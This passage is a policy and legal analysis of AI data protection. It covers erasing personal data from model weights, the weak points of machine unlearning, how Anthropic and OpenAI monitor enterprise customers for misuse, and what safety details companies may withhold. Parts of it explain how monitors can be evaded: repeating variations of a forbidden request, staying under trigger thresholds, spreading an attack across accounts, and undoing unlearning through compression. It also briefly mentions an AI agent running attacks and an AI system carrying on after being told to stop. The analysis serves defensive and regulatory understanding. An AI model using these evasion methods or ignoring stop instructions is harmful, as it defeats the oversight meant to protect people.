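The EDPB has the better argument. Any digital file consists of fragments that mean nothing separately, so the question is whether someone can extract the information. The ChatGPT experiment also weakens Hamburg's point about effort, since the researchers checked their results against public web text without needing OpenAI's training data. Hamburg is right that a model does not work like a database and retains only a small part of its training text word for word. That is a reason to test each model,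 as the EDPB requires, rather than exempt them all.

The Swiss law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* takes a middle position: the prompt is what makes someone identifiable, and each application needs its own assessment. Germany's federal data protection authority (BfDI) sided with the EDPB when it opened its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025).

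Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. That month the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures used to train it. Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data. However, the Munich judges accepted that weights can hold a text, which Hamburg's data protection authority denies.

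### What the 2026 drafts add

The EDPB published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* on 7 July 2026, and the consultation closed on 30 October. The guidelines treat data as anonymous if nobody can isolate a record that belongs to one individual, link a record to other data about the same person, or draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about someone. The Board expressly applies the inference test to AI models, because a prompt can reveal new information about a particular individual.

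An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data under test, and does not simply follow from general knowledge. Suppose a model answers that a named baker in a small town went bankrupt in 2011. To find out whether the answer relies on his data, the EDPB proposes a comparison. Let *D* be the original training data, *D′* the same data without anything about the baker, and *A* the process that turns data into a model:

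- If *A(D)* and *A(D′)* both give the answer equally well, it comes from the population at large or from general knowledge.
- If only *A(D)* gives it, the model relies on the baker's data and relates to him.

Researchers also judge whether data has been erased from a model by checking that it behaves like a model that never saw the data. Building that comparison model, *A(D′)*, means training again. The Board offers less demanding options, such as tracing how the model reached the inference or showing that general knowledge would have been enough, though a developer can hardly show the second for an obscure bankruptcy.

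Anonymity also depends on who holds the data, so the same model could be anonymous for a customer and personal for the developer. The Board recommends reassessing anonymity periodically because re-identification tends to become easier over time, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Anonymous or not?* (2026). The guidelines do not settle whether anonymizing data satisfies a duty to erase them.

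The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover data that companies collect from other people's websites, but not a company's own data, such as its users' chats. According to Secure Privacy's *EDPB Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* (2026), the Board accepts that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model, and treats this permanence as a factor in weighing a developer's interests against people's rights. It expects developers to use filters and continuously monitor outputs when a model may have absorbed sensitive data, and to use machine unlearning once that becomes reliable.

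Critics consider this too lenient. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that reducing harm is not the same as removing the data. The American privacy group EPIC urged the Board to state more firmly that scraping for AI training is nearly always illegal. That would prevent the problem for future models but would not remove anyone's data from existing ones.

People may first have to supply information that identifies them in the data, as with the chats that Google disconnects from accounts. A name and a screenshot of the model's answer may be enough to find the passage in the training set, but they do not help locate it in the weights.

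### When the model invents the data

The Vienna privacy group noyb has filed two complaints about false statements. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying it could block it only by blocking everything else about him too. The Irish authority received the case in September 2024 and was still handling it when noyb filed the second complaint in March 2025.

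That complaint, to the Norwegian authority, concerned a man who ChatGPT had said murdered two of his children. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped producing it after OpenAI added web search. noyb still asked the authority to order OpenAI to adjust the model, because the false information might remain inside it. noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, hoping to keep the case in Norway.

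Deleting training data does not help in such cases, because the data probably contain no record of the murders. Even a model retrained without the man's data might invent another story about him. The GDPR still applies to the false answer, because inaccurate information about a person is personal data. Hamburg and the EDPB would agree on that and disagree only about whether OpenAI must change the model or may just block the answer.

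### Filters, unlearning and retraining

| Remedy | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Blocks answers that contain certain names or details | The data stay in the weights |
| Machine unlearning | Adjusts the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data | Researchers can often bring the data back |
| Retraining | Builds a new model without the data | Very expensive, and only removes what the developer can find |

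Filters are quick to add but imprecise. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names, including "David Mayer", which many people share. A filter also requires the company to keep a list of the people whose data it is supposed to erase. Once the developer has published the weights, a filter protects nobody, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it.

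Retraining without the person's data is the only remedy that clearly works. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. If a company retrained a model that expensive every month to handle 1,000 erasure requests, each request would cost over $100,000. Splitting the data among many small models and retraining only the affected one costs less, but a frontier model needs to learn from all its data together.

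Machine unlearning is meant to avoid this expense. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons from a model with seven billion parameters. Its score on multiple-choice questions about the subject fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. This small loss of general knowledge contradicts Hamburg's concern that nobody can adjust specific parameters without endangering the whole model.

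However, the knowledge was not really gone. Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the dangerous abilities by training such a model on ten unrelated examples. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, and the models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the others.

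Ordinary compression, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, can undo unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their usefulness retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after heavy compression. This matters for the EDPB's test, which takes account of direct access to the model, because a user could undo the unlearning without attacking the model, just by compressing a published copy to run on a laptop.

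Personal data pose an additional problem because erasure requests keep arriving. *MUSE* (Shi et al., 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on news articles and books. Most reduced the model's general usefulness, and they performed badly when requests came in series.

Newer methods are more promising. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a new model to imitate an unlearned one and matched the robustness of full retraining with 60–80% of the computation. That is still far too much computation for a single erasure request, and the experiments removed whole subjects or skills from small models, not facts about one person.

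A developer can also limit memorisation during training. *Differential privacy* adds noise to the model's adjustments to limit how much any single passage can change the result. Google used it in 2025 to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens separately, so it gives much weaker protection to someone who appears in hundreds of documents.

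### Where erasure meets safety duties

The AI Act's duty to document training data does not conflict with erasure, because it covers where the data came from and how the provider selected them, not every page. A provider can delete a person's phone number from the data without changing the documentation.

Deleting the whole training set soon after training is harder to reconcile with safety, because the developer needs the original text to check whether the model memorised or invented a suspicious answer and whether somebody planted harmful material in the data. Both laws allow the developer to keep a restricted copy for a limited time, but each month of storage weakens the protection of the people whose data is kept.

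Erasing personal data can also conflict with the need for **repeatable evaluations**. The Code of Practice calls for tests that others can reproduce, which is difficult if the tested version of the model no longer exists. A developer that replaces a model after unlearning may want to keep the old weights, which still contain the person's data. It could restrict access to a few evaluators, and the EDPB's distinction between public and internal models would help it argue that nobody is likely to extract the data. The Code's ten-year rule covers records of the tests, so it doesn't justify keeping the old weights that long.

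Re-evaluating a model after erasing data adds work but does not by itself create a legal conflict. Signatories of the Code must update their risk assessment when a change materially undermines it, and if the change is deliberate, they must finish the update before releasing it. California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified frontier model. Unlearning one phone number should not trigger either duty by itself. But *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a careful developer would at least rerun its main safety tests. The developer could collect erasure requests for the next scheduled release and filter the model's outputs until then. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", and whether months of filtering would satisfy that depends largely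 on whether the weights count as personal data.

A direct conflict could arise if a European authority ordered a company to destroy a model while an American court required the company to preserve it as evidence. Within the EU, an order to destroy a model could conflict with a request from the AI Office to examine it. The exception for legal obligations under EU law could let the company keep a sealed copy until the AI Office finished its examination.

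## How have AI companies changed their monitoring to meet privacy demands?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both changed how they monitor business customers for misuse of their models. Each now offers a system in which the customer keeps the conversations, and the AI company's software, but not its staff, checks them for signs of danger. In June, before offering this system, Anthropic began storing businesses' conversations with its strongest models for 30 days, but by September it had promised many of them a way to avoid that storage.

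### Why checking one request at a time is not enough

Many businesses want *zero data retention* (ZDR), under which the AI company does not keep their prompts and outputs after processing them. Safety checks can still run under ZDR, since a classifier can score each request as it arrives and block the answer before the company discards the text. But ZDR rules out *cross-session monitoring*, which relies on stored data to find patterns of misuse across many conversations or accounts.

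Suppose a thief steals the login of an engineer at an insurance company. On Monday he asks the model for a script that lists every machine on a network. On Wednesday he asks how a certain backup program stores its passwords, and on Friday how to move a very large folder overnight. System administrators ask such questions every day, so a monitoring system is unlikely to notice the theft unless it can compare these requests with one another and with the engineer's usual requests.

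A hypothetical example shows how much stored records can help a company identify attackers. Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and a certain kind of request is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 3 in a million, which is too low to act on. After 12 such requests, if each counts as independent evidence, the odds are 3<sup>12</sup> (about 530,000) times higher than at the start, and the chance is about 35%. The real figure would be lower, because honest security testers also send these requests in batches. Still, a company that has discarded the first 11 requests cannot make this calculation.

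Repeated attempts also help an attacker get past a check that keeps no record of earlier requests. If each variation of a forbidden request had a 0.5% chance of success, 500 variations would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.995<sup>500</sup>) of at least one success. A company could catch this without storing conversations by counting how often each account triggers the classifier.

The stolen login is harder to catch with so little data, because none of the thief's requests would produce a score worth keeping. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who argues that security teams have worked with derived measurements for a generation, but that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. How much it must retain depends on the kind of misuse, which matters legally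 because the GDPR allows only the storage that a purpose requires.

In September 2026 Anthropic described an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next (Pogorelec, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, 2026). The danger can also come from the model itself. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that carries on after its user has told it to stop. Any single action may look harmless to a monitor that cannot see the user's instruction from an hour before.

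### Anthropic's 30-day rule

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's policy was to keep prompts and outputs from its "Covered Models" for at least 30 days on every platform, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic uses the term for models whose abilities it considers a substantial step up in risk. The first were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same model with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, zero data retention (ZDR) is not available in workspaces that can access these models.

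Customers with ZDR could use older models as before. They could also turn on retention in only one workspace, so a bank could try Fable 5 on public documents without exposing its clients' files.

To limit the intrusion, Anthropic by default let none of its staff read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each time they did so. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty required keeping it longer. Customers could also ask for their own encryption keys and a record of access.

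Business customers objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the new models.

Their reasons were partly administrative. A business that lets a new vendor hold sensitive data may have to notify all of its customers and update their contracts. It also has rules about who may see certain information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, which a firm's own staff have the training and clearance to handle. Many customers told Anthropic that only their own staff could review flags. This fits the design Anthropic later chose, although much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and from customers who helped it build the replacement.

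### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) for business customers with zero data retention (ZDR). In its announcement, OpenAI said that some recent models had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content. It did not name Anthropic, but Axios made the comparison in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

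As OpenAI described it, the system works in five steps:

1. The customer sends a request, and OpenAI's existing classifiers check it on its own.
2. The prompt and response go into storage. The customer can use infrastructure that it controls, or OpenAI can store the data and encrypt them with keys that only the customer holds.
3. Automated systems read related interactions together and look for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get round safeguards or coordination between accounts.
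4. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives a limited signal giving the category and severity of the activity. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates in its own records and can choose to send OpenAI the relevant content, for example to appeal.

The exception for suspected child abuse images remains, so OpenAI still keeps those for manual review.

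OpenAI promised to begin the rollout in September and to publish a technical white paper. It has since added PSP to its developer documentation as an option for ZDR customers who set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. The white paper now exists, since the documentation refers to its Appendix A.

The documentation also shows that ZDR is less absolute than its name suggests. Some features, such as fine-tuning a model or processing requests in batches, do not support it. More importantly, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for certain models from particular customers, after notifying them in writing, and it has two substitutes:

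- Under *Private Retention*, formerly "Eyes Off", OpenAI stores conversations in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Automated systems can review them, but people may not unless the law requires it.
- Under *Safety Retention*, which OpenAI can impose if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep the conversations that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read them.

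OpenAI's Safety Retention is similar to what Anthropic imposed on everyone in June, but OpenAI applies it only to selected customers. This is easier to defend as proportionate, though OpenAI must first have some reason to suspect those customers.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, previewed the company's alternative in a television interview in late August. On 1 September the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) alongside a new model, Fable 5.1. It had designed EFS with more than 100 customers and a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

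Anthropic temporarily restored ZDR for eligible customers of its Fable models until EFS was ready. The arrangement covers only customers' own internal business applications, so a software company that builds Claude into a product for others needs a separate agreement. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and usage policy still apply, and the company can withdraw the arrangement, for instance in response to misuse.

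Under EFS, the customer's prompts and outputs are stored in its own cloud account, where it controls the encryption keys, access rules and audit log. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. Flags go to the customer, whose staff handle them.

Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a business that wants all three has to choose each one.

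The public beta opened in late November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. When the system detects a threat, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can retrieve from its storage or feed into its existing security software. According to Pogorelec, a case contains neither prompts nor responses, so an investigator has to look up the conversations separately. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers cannot read the content, and nobody uses it to train models or classifiers.

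On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards, and all data stay within its environment. Microsoft's Foundry platform was not yet supported.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI |
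| Who holds the encryption keys | Anthropic or the cloud provider, unless the customer opts for its own keys | The customer | The customer |
| What the automated systems read | Stored prompts and outputs | A rolling window of stored prompts and outputs | Related interactions |
| What the AI company's staff learn from a flag | The flagged content | Anthropic's announcement describes no signal to Anthropic | Category and severity |
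| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, though OpenAI decides on penalties |

Anthropic still requires some customers to retain data, although some headlines announced that it had dropped the requirement. According to The Stack, customers on EFS must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. The 30-day rule also remains the default for businesses that do not qualify for an exemption, and it has applied to Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 since Anthropic added them to its list on 9 November.

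### What AI companies lose when their staff cannot read flagged content

Anthropic accepts that a human reviewer is still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under EFS the reviewer works for the customer, which is sometimes an improvement. For example, an insurance company's security team can quickly find out whether its engineer was on holiday when somebody used his login, while Anthropic's staff could not.

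Customers know less about other dangers. Anthropic can train a few specialists to recognise a suspicious question about viruses, and they see flags from thousands of organisations. A bank's security team has probably never seen such a question. This lack of expertise is a bigger problem than the number of flags. If a bank had 2 million conversations a month and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, as in the earlier hypothetical example, its staff would receive about 2,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take one full-time analyst.

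When an AI company reads flagged conversations, its staff can study new ways attackers disguise requests and improve the classifier for all customers. Under EFS, nobody may use a customer's conversations to train classifiers. A bank that is attacked can volunteer what it found, but it has its own reasons to keep quiet about a break-in.

Attackers can also spread their work across several customers. If a group steals logins from five companies and uses each company's logins for a fifth of its attack, each company's storage holds only a fragment of the activity. Anthropic justified its 30-day rule by the need to compare activity across accounts. Neither company explained in its announcement whether its new system can compare the accounts of different customers. To do so, the AI company would have to keep some data itself, such as a record of past flags.

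OpenAI's system may also make it hardest for customers with the strictest confidentiality duties to appeal a wrong flag. Suppose a security firm has a contract to test a hospital's defences, and the system reports "offensive cyber activity, high severity". OpenAI cannot see the contract or the conversation. If it suspends the account, the firm can clear itself by sharing the evidence, but its client may have forbidden that.

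#### A dishonest customer

Sending alerts to the customer assumes that the customer wants to stop the misuse. This is reasonable if someone has stolen a login or an employee is acting alone. It fails if the organisation itself is the attacker, because the alert only warns the attackers that they have been detected. A small company set up as a front could read its Safety Cases, learn what triggers them and adjust its behaviour.

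PSP handles this case better in theory, because OpenAI still receives the category and severity of each risk. A customer can ignore its alerts, but OpenAI can still see that they keep coming. OpenAI can then suspend the account, or it can give written notice, move the customer to Safety Retention and read what its classifiers flag. The notice gives a dishonest customer time to stop before OpenAI starts reading.

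Anthropic's other defences are its control over who is eligible for EFS and its real-time classifiers, which can still block a dangerous answer whatever the customer does with its alerts. These defences are weakest against misuse spread thinly over time, which cross-session monitoring is meant to catch.

The customer also controls the evidence, since businesses store the data under their own retention policies, according to The Stack. In principle, a dishonest customer could choose a very short retention period or delete incriminating records. A well-built system would treat a gap in the records as a warning sign, but the announcements do not discuss this.

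Gogia expects verification to be harder than building the systems. The AI company has to trust that the stored records are complete, and the customer has to trust that the software reads them only for safety and returns only the promised signal.

#### No published detection rates

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate for cross-session monitoring. CX Today quotes Anthropic's claim that EFS gives customers complete privacy while being "state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use". The claim about preventing adversarial use cannot be assessed without figures. The claim of complete privacy is an exaggeration, because EFS creates a safety log for software to read, whereas plain ZDR creates none.

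The companies could measure how well the systems work without exposing any customer's data. They could hire testers to simulate attacks through ordinary business accounts, some in one session and some spread over weeks, and publish the share of attacks each method caught. The same test could compare EFS with the 30-day rule to show how much safety is lost for the sake of privacy. Similarly, EU law already requires messaging companies that scan for child sexual abuse to publish their false alarm rates every year.

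The lack of figures also matters for the GDPR's necessity test, which depends on whether a less intrusive system would work about as well. By offering EFS, Anthropic has made it harder to argue that it needs to hold its other business customers' conversations itself, unless it can show that EFS works less well or that those customers could not run it.

### Did privacy law drive the changes?

CX Today attributes the retreat largely to privacy law, reporting that regulated businesses could not use the models because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR and other privacy rules. This overstates the GDPR, which has no general ban on a supplier storing prompts for 30 days. OpenAI does so by default for businesses without ZDR. The supplier and the customer need a suitable contract, a legal basis for each purpose and a justified retention period. Meeting these requirements can be difficult,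 particularly with health data.

The customers Anthropic names most prominently are American banks, including Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo, which is also evidence against the GDPR being the main cause of the changes. Neither company's announcement mentions an order or investigation by a data protection authority.

The companies say they made the changes because their customers have confidentiality duties. OpenAI cites businesses' security obligations and their commitments to the people they serve, and Anthropic cites rules that tightly govern who may see certain information. Many of these duties are legal. A hospital in the United States must protect patient records under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and a law firm must keep its clients' secrets. The law therefore contributed substantially to the changes, but mostly through duties that bind the customers. The AI companies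 changed course because they were losing business, and no regulator had to act.

Commercial pressure explains the timing better than any legal deadline. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic earned most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public. OpenAI's preview came less than two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic could hardly have consulted more than 100 customers in that time, so OpenAI probably sped up the change rather than caused it.

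AI safety law does not explain the June rule either, since none of it required Anthropic to store customers' conversations. The company justified the rule by citing its models' abilities. Both new systems fit the privacy-preserving logging suggested in the Code of Practice fairly well, but they may be less convenient after a serious incident. Anthropic would have to ask an EFS customer for the inputs and outputs that led to the harm before it could analyse them.

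The GDPR still applies to AI companies that use the new systems. Customer-held keys prevent the AI company's staff from opening the files, but the automated reviewer must be able to read the text. Software that reads a German employee's prompt is processing her personal data, so the scanning needs a legal basis. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the trade press that such systems might comply with the GDPR and HIPAA, depending on the details and on what regulators say.

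Customers also take on duties they did not have under ZDR. A business that stores weeks of its employees' and clients' prompts has to decide when to delete them, answer erasure requests and protect them from theft. In a lawsuit, the other side can request them, as the news publishers requested ChatGPT's logs. The AI company has less to hand over because the customer holds the records.

### Consumers gained nothing equivalent

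Neither system includes consumer accounts. PSP does not cover ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's June policy still applies to subscribers outside its enterprise plans. The policy changed little for them, because Anthropic already stored consumers' chats.

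If a hospital uses a covered model through EFS to summarise a patient's notes, nobody at Anthropic can read them, but if the patient describes the same illness to Claude at home, Anthropic stores the chat and its staff may read it if a classifier flags it. This difference is odd under privacy law, because the GDPR protects the patient's health data equally in both cases. The changes went to the customers with the most bargaining power and gave individuals' sensitive data no added protection, which is the best evidence that privacy law was not the main force behind them.

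Part of the difference is justified. Consumers have no security team to review alerts, and an alert sent to the account holder would go to the person under suspicion, so the company normally has to review it. Most consumers also have no cloud account in which to store their own logs.

Other parts of the design could easily be applied to consumer chats. An AI company could encrypt consumers' safety copies with keys that its ordinary staff cannot use, let software do the first review, and unlock a conversation only after a second system had confirmed the flag. It could also record all human access and show the user that record once an investigation had closed. Even under its 30-day rule, Anthropic promised business customers a log that reviewers cannot alter. Consumers' chats are at least as personal as a company's files, and a data protection authority could reasonably ask why they do not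 get the same protection.

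## What must a company publish about safety, and what may it withhold for security?

AI companies must publish some account of their safety work in both the EU and the United States, but they may leave out details that would help an attacker or expose trade secrets. The laws differ most in who sees the omitted details. EU regulators receive the full text of most of these documents, while California leaves it with the company.

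### What each law makes public

The DSA requires the most documents. Intermediary services, except small ones, must publish a report on their content moderation every year, and designated services must publish one every six months. These reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of the automated tools. The first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission.

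A designated service must also publish its risk assessment, the measures it took, an independent auditor's report and its response to the auditor's recommendations. European Commission guidance says it must do so within three months of receiving the audit. The first audit is due a year after the heavier duties begin, so ChatGPT's first reports should appear by about April 2028. Companies have to publish only the current year's assessment, so OpenAI's first one, due by January 2027, may never become public. The Commission encourages companies to publish their first assessment anyway.

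The AI Act requires companies to publish much less. The law firm Kennedys distinguishes three audiences: the AI Office, which can see the technical documentation, the companies that build on the model, and the public. The public gets a summary of the training content, which lists the main sources in general terms. Test results and safeguards belong in the technical documentation, so the Act itself does not require companies to publish them.

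The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio and other independent experts drafted, partly fills this gap. Its signatories commit to publishing summaries of their safety framework and of each *Model Report*, a file on one model's risks and safeguards. They must publish these only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and not for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as signatories, and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only. Meta is not listed, so the Code does not require it to publish summaries.

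The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish the framework itself, which must cover ten topics, including how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

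New York's version is nearly identical, but California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. General statements of intent that are acceptable in California might therefore fail in New York from 1 January 2027. New York's new office can also write detailed rules, a power that California did not give its own agency, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

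### Who checks the redactions?

| Document | Grounds for withholding | Must the public be told that something is missing? | Who receives the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA risk and audit reports | Confidential information of the company or its users, serious security weaknesses, public security, harm to users | Yes, according to the Commission's guidance | The Commission and the national regulator |
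| AI Act training summary | Trade secrets, which the company can protect by keeping the summary general | No | The AI Office can request the technical documentation |
| Code of Practice summaries | The effectiveness of safety and security measures, sensitive commercial information | No | The AI Office |
| SB 53 framework and transparency reports | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, compliance with federal or state law | Yes, as far as the reason for the redaction allows | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years |
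| RAISE Act framework and transparency reports | The same as in California | The same as in California | Nobody automatically, but the new office may require frameworks |

The DSA's wording seems more generous to companies than SB 53's. Under Article 42(5), which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, a company may remove information if it "considers" that publication "might" cause one of the listed harms. SB 53 allows only redactions that are "necessary" to protect the listed interests.

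The DSA is stricter in practice because regulators check what companies redact. The company must send them the complete report with its reasons for each redaction. Information counts as confidential only if few people know it, its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at stake deserves protection when weighed against the public's interest in knowing. The Commission does not accept generic claims or claims that a whole report is confidential. Excessive redactions may themselves breach the DSA. In California, no official sees the redacted text unless the attorney general has some reason to investigate.

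Companies may overlook that, under the first part of the confidentiality test, a developer that has published a fact in California can hardly call the same fact confidential in its DSA report. The law that requires the most disclosure on a subject therefore largely determines what is public everywhere.

The AI Office may also receive an incomplete Model Report, because signatories may redact parts of it if national security law requires this. For example, if an American developer and the US government tested a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons and the results were classified, the AI Office might not see them. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although the AI Office may accept an interim version and allow up to 15 more business days. Signatories must also give the AI Office their framework, unredacted, within five business days of approving it.

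Regulators also keep the full reports from the public. In 2023 somebody filed an EU freedom of information request for X's first risk assessment. The European Commission refused, and the applicant complained to the European Ombudsman. The Commission told the Ombudsman that early release could interfere with the audit and discourage companies from including certain information in their reports. The risk that companies will leave information out is a good reason to keep the complete text confidential, but a weaker reason to make the public wait more than a year for a redacted version.

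### Which details help an attacker?

The security argument for withholding information is strongest for the rules that trigger a safety system. Suppose a company reviews any account with 20 blocked requests in one day. An attacker who knows this can send 19 a day and try 500 variations of a forbidden question in 27 days without triggering a review. With 27 accounts, he needs only one day. He could discover the limit by testing it with a few accounts he is willing to lose, so secrecy only delays him.

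The public gains almost nothing from knowing that the limit is 20. To judge the system, outsiders need to know what share of simulated attacks it caught and how many harmless users it flagged. The company can publish both figures and keep the rule secret. A breakdown by subject is riskier to publish and should go only to regulators. If attackers learned that the system caught 98% of test questions about viruses but 70% of those about toxins, they would know to start with toxins.

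The DSA may already require companies to publish some of these figures. Its definition of content moderation includes detecting information from users that breaks a service's own terms. That seems to cover a classifier that checks prompts for weapons questions, at least in the search function, so OpenAI may have to publish an indicator of that classifier's accuracy. The definition is a weaker fit for a classifier that checks the model's answers, because users don't supply those answers.

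Companies can also safely publish some parts of their dangerous-capability test results but not others. An attacker could use published scores to choose a model, but he could also do that by asking several models the same question. The test questions, the model's best answers and the prompts that got past its refusals would help him much more. Publishing the questions would also make the test less reliable, because later models might train on them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries of results, which is about the right amount to disclose.

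A company should not publish who can copy a model's weights, which suppliers maintain the servers or what the last security review found, because these details would help a thief. But it can state how strong its protection is without explaining how it works. The Code requires signatories to specify which attackers their security should stop. It describes outside attackers who do not work for a government as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If a company announced that it could withstand such a group, readers would also learn that it was not promising to withstand a foreign intelligence service.

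### Why outsiders want to read more

Critics of secrecy reply that nobody can check a safety claim without seeing the evidence. A company has reasons to describe its safeguards favourably, and it could call either a good system or a poor one "robust monitoring". SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Outsiders who cannot see the tests will rarely be able to prove a statement false. Secrecy can also make models less safe by preventing independent researchers from finding flaws the developer missed and competitors from copying safeguards that work.

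Other checks can partly substitute for publication. The AI Office can read the full documents, but the public then has to trust the office. SB 53 protects employees who handle critical safety risks if they report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. Outside evaluators can test a model, but they often get limited access and little time. The Code requires signatories to include any available reports from these evaluators in the Model Report, while letting the evaluators control what they publish.

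Security concerns justify withholding trigger rules, test materials and known weaknesses, but not overall error rates, test scores or the level of danger at which a company has promised to act.

### What OpenAI's framework leaves out

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its safety framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the Code. It sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningfully more help making known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. Outsiders can discuss whether that threshold is right, but they cannot tell from the document how OpenAI decides that a model has crossed it.

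| Subject | What the framework contains | What it leaves out | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for each tier | Performance levels set in advance, plus expert judgement | The levels themselves | Flexibility; publishing them would help attackers little |
| Monitoring after release | Classifiers, automated detection, human review | Trigger rules and error rates | Security, but only for the rules |
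| Protection of weights | Encryption, logging, approval by several people | How many people have access, and which attackers the protection should stop | Partly security |
| Future models | A promise to keep updating the document | When OpenAI expects its models to reach a higher tier | Commercial secrecy |
| Nuclear weapons | A statement that OpenAI cannot study the subject fully | Detailed tests | Much of the information is classified |

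The reasons in the last column are inferences, except the one for nuclear weapons, which OpenAI gives itself. The framework contains no marked redactions. SB 53 requires a developer to explain text it redacts, but not details it never included. A company can therefore avoid the redaction rules by writing in general terms, and readers cannot tell whether it is protecting a detail or has not worked one out. The full framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office should be more informative, because the Code requires OpenAI to estimate when future models will reach higher tiers.

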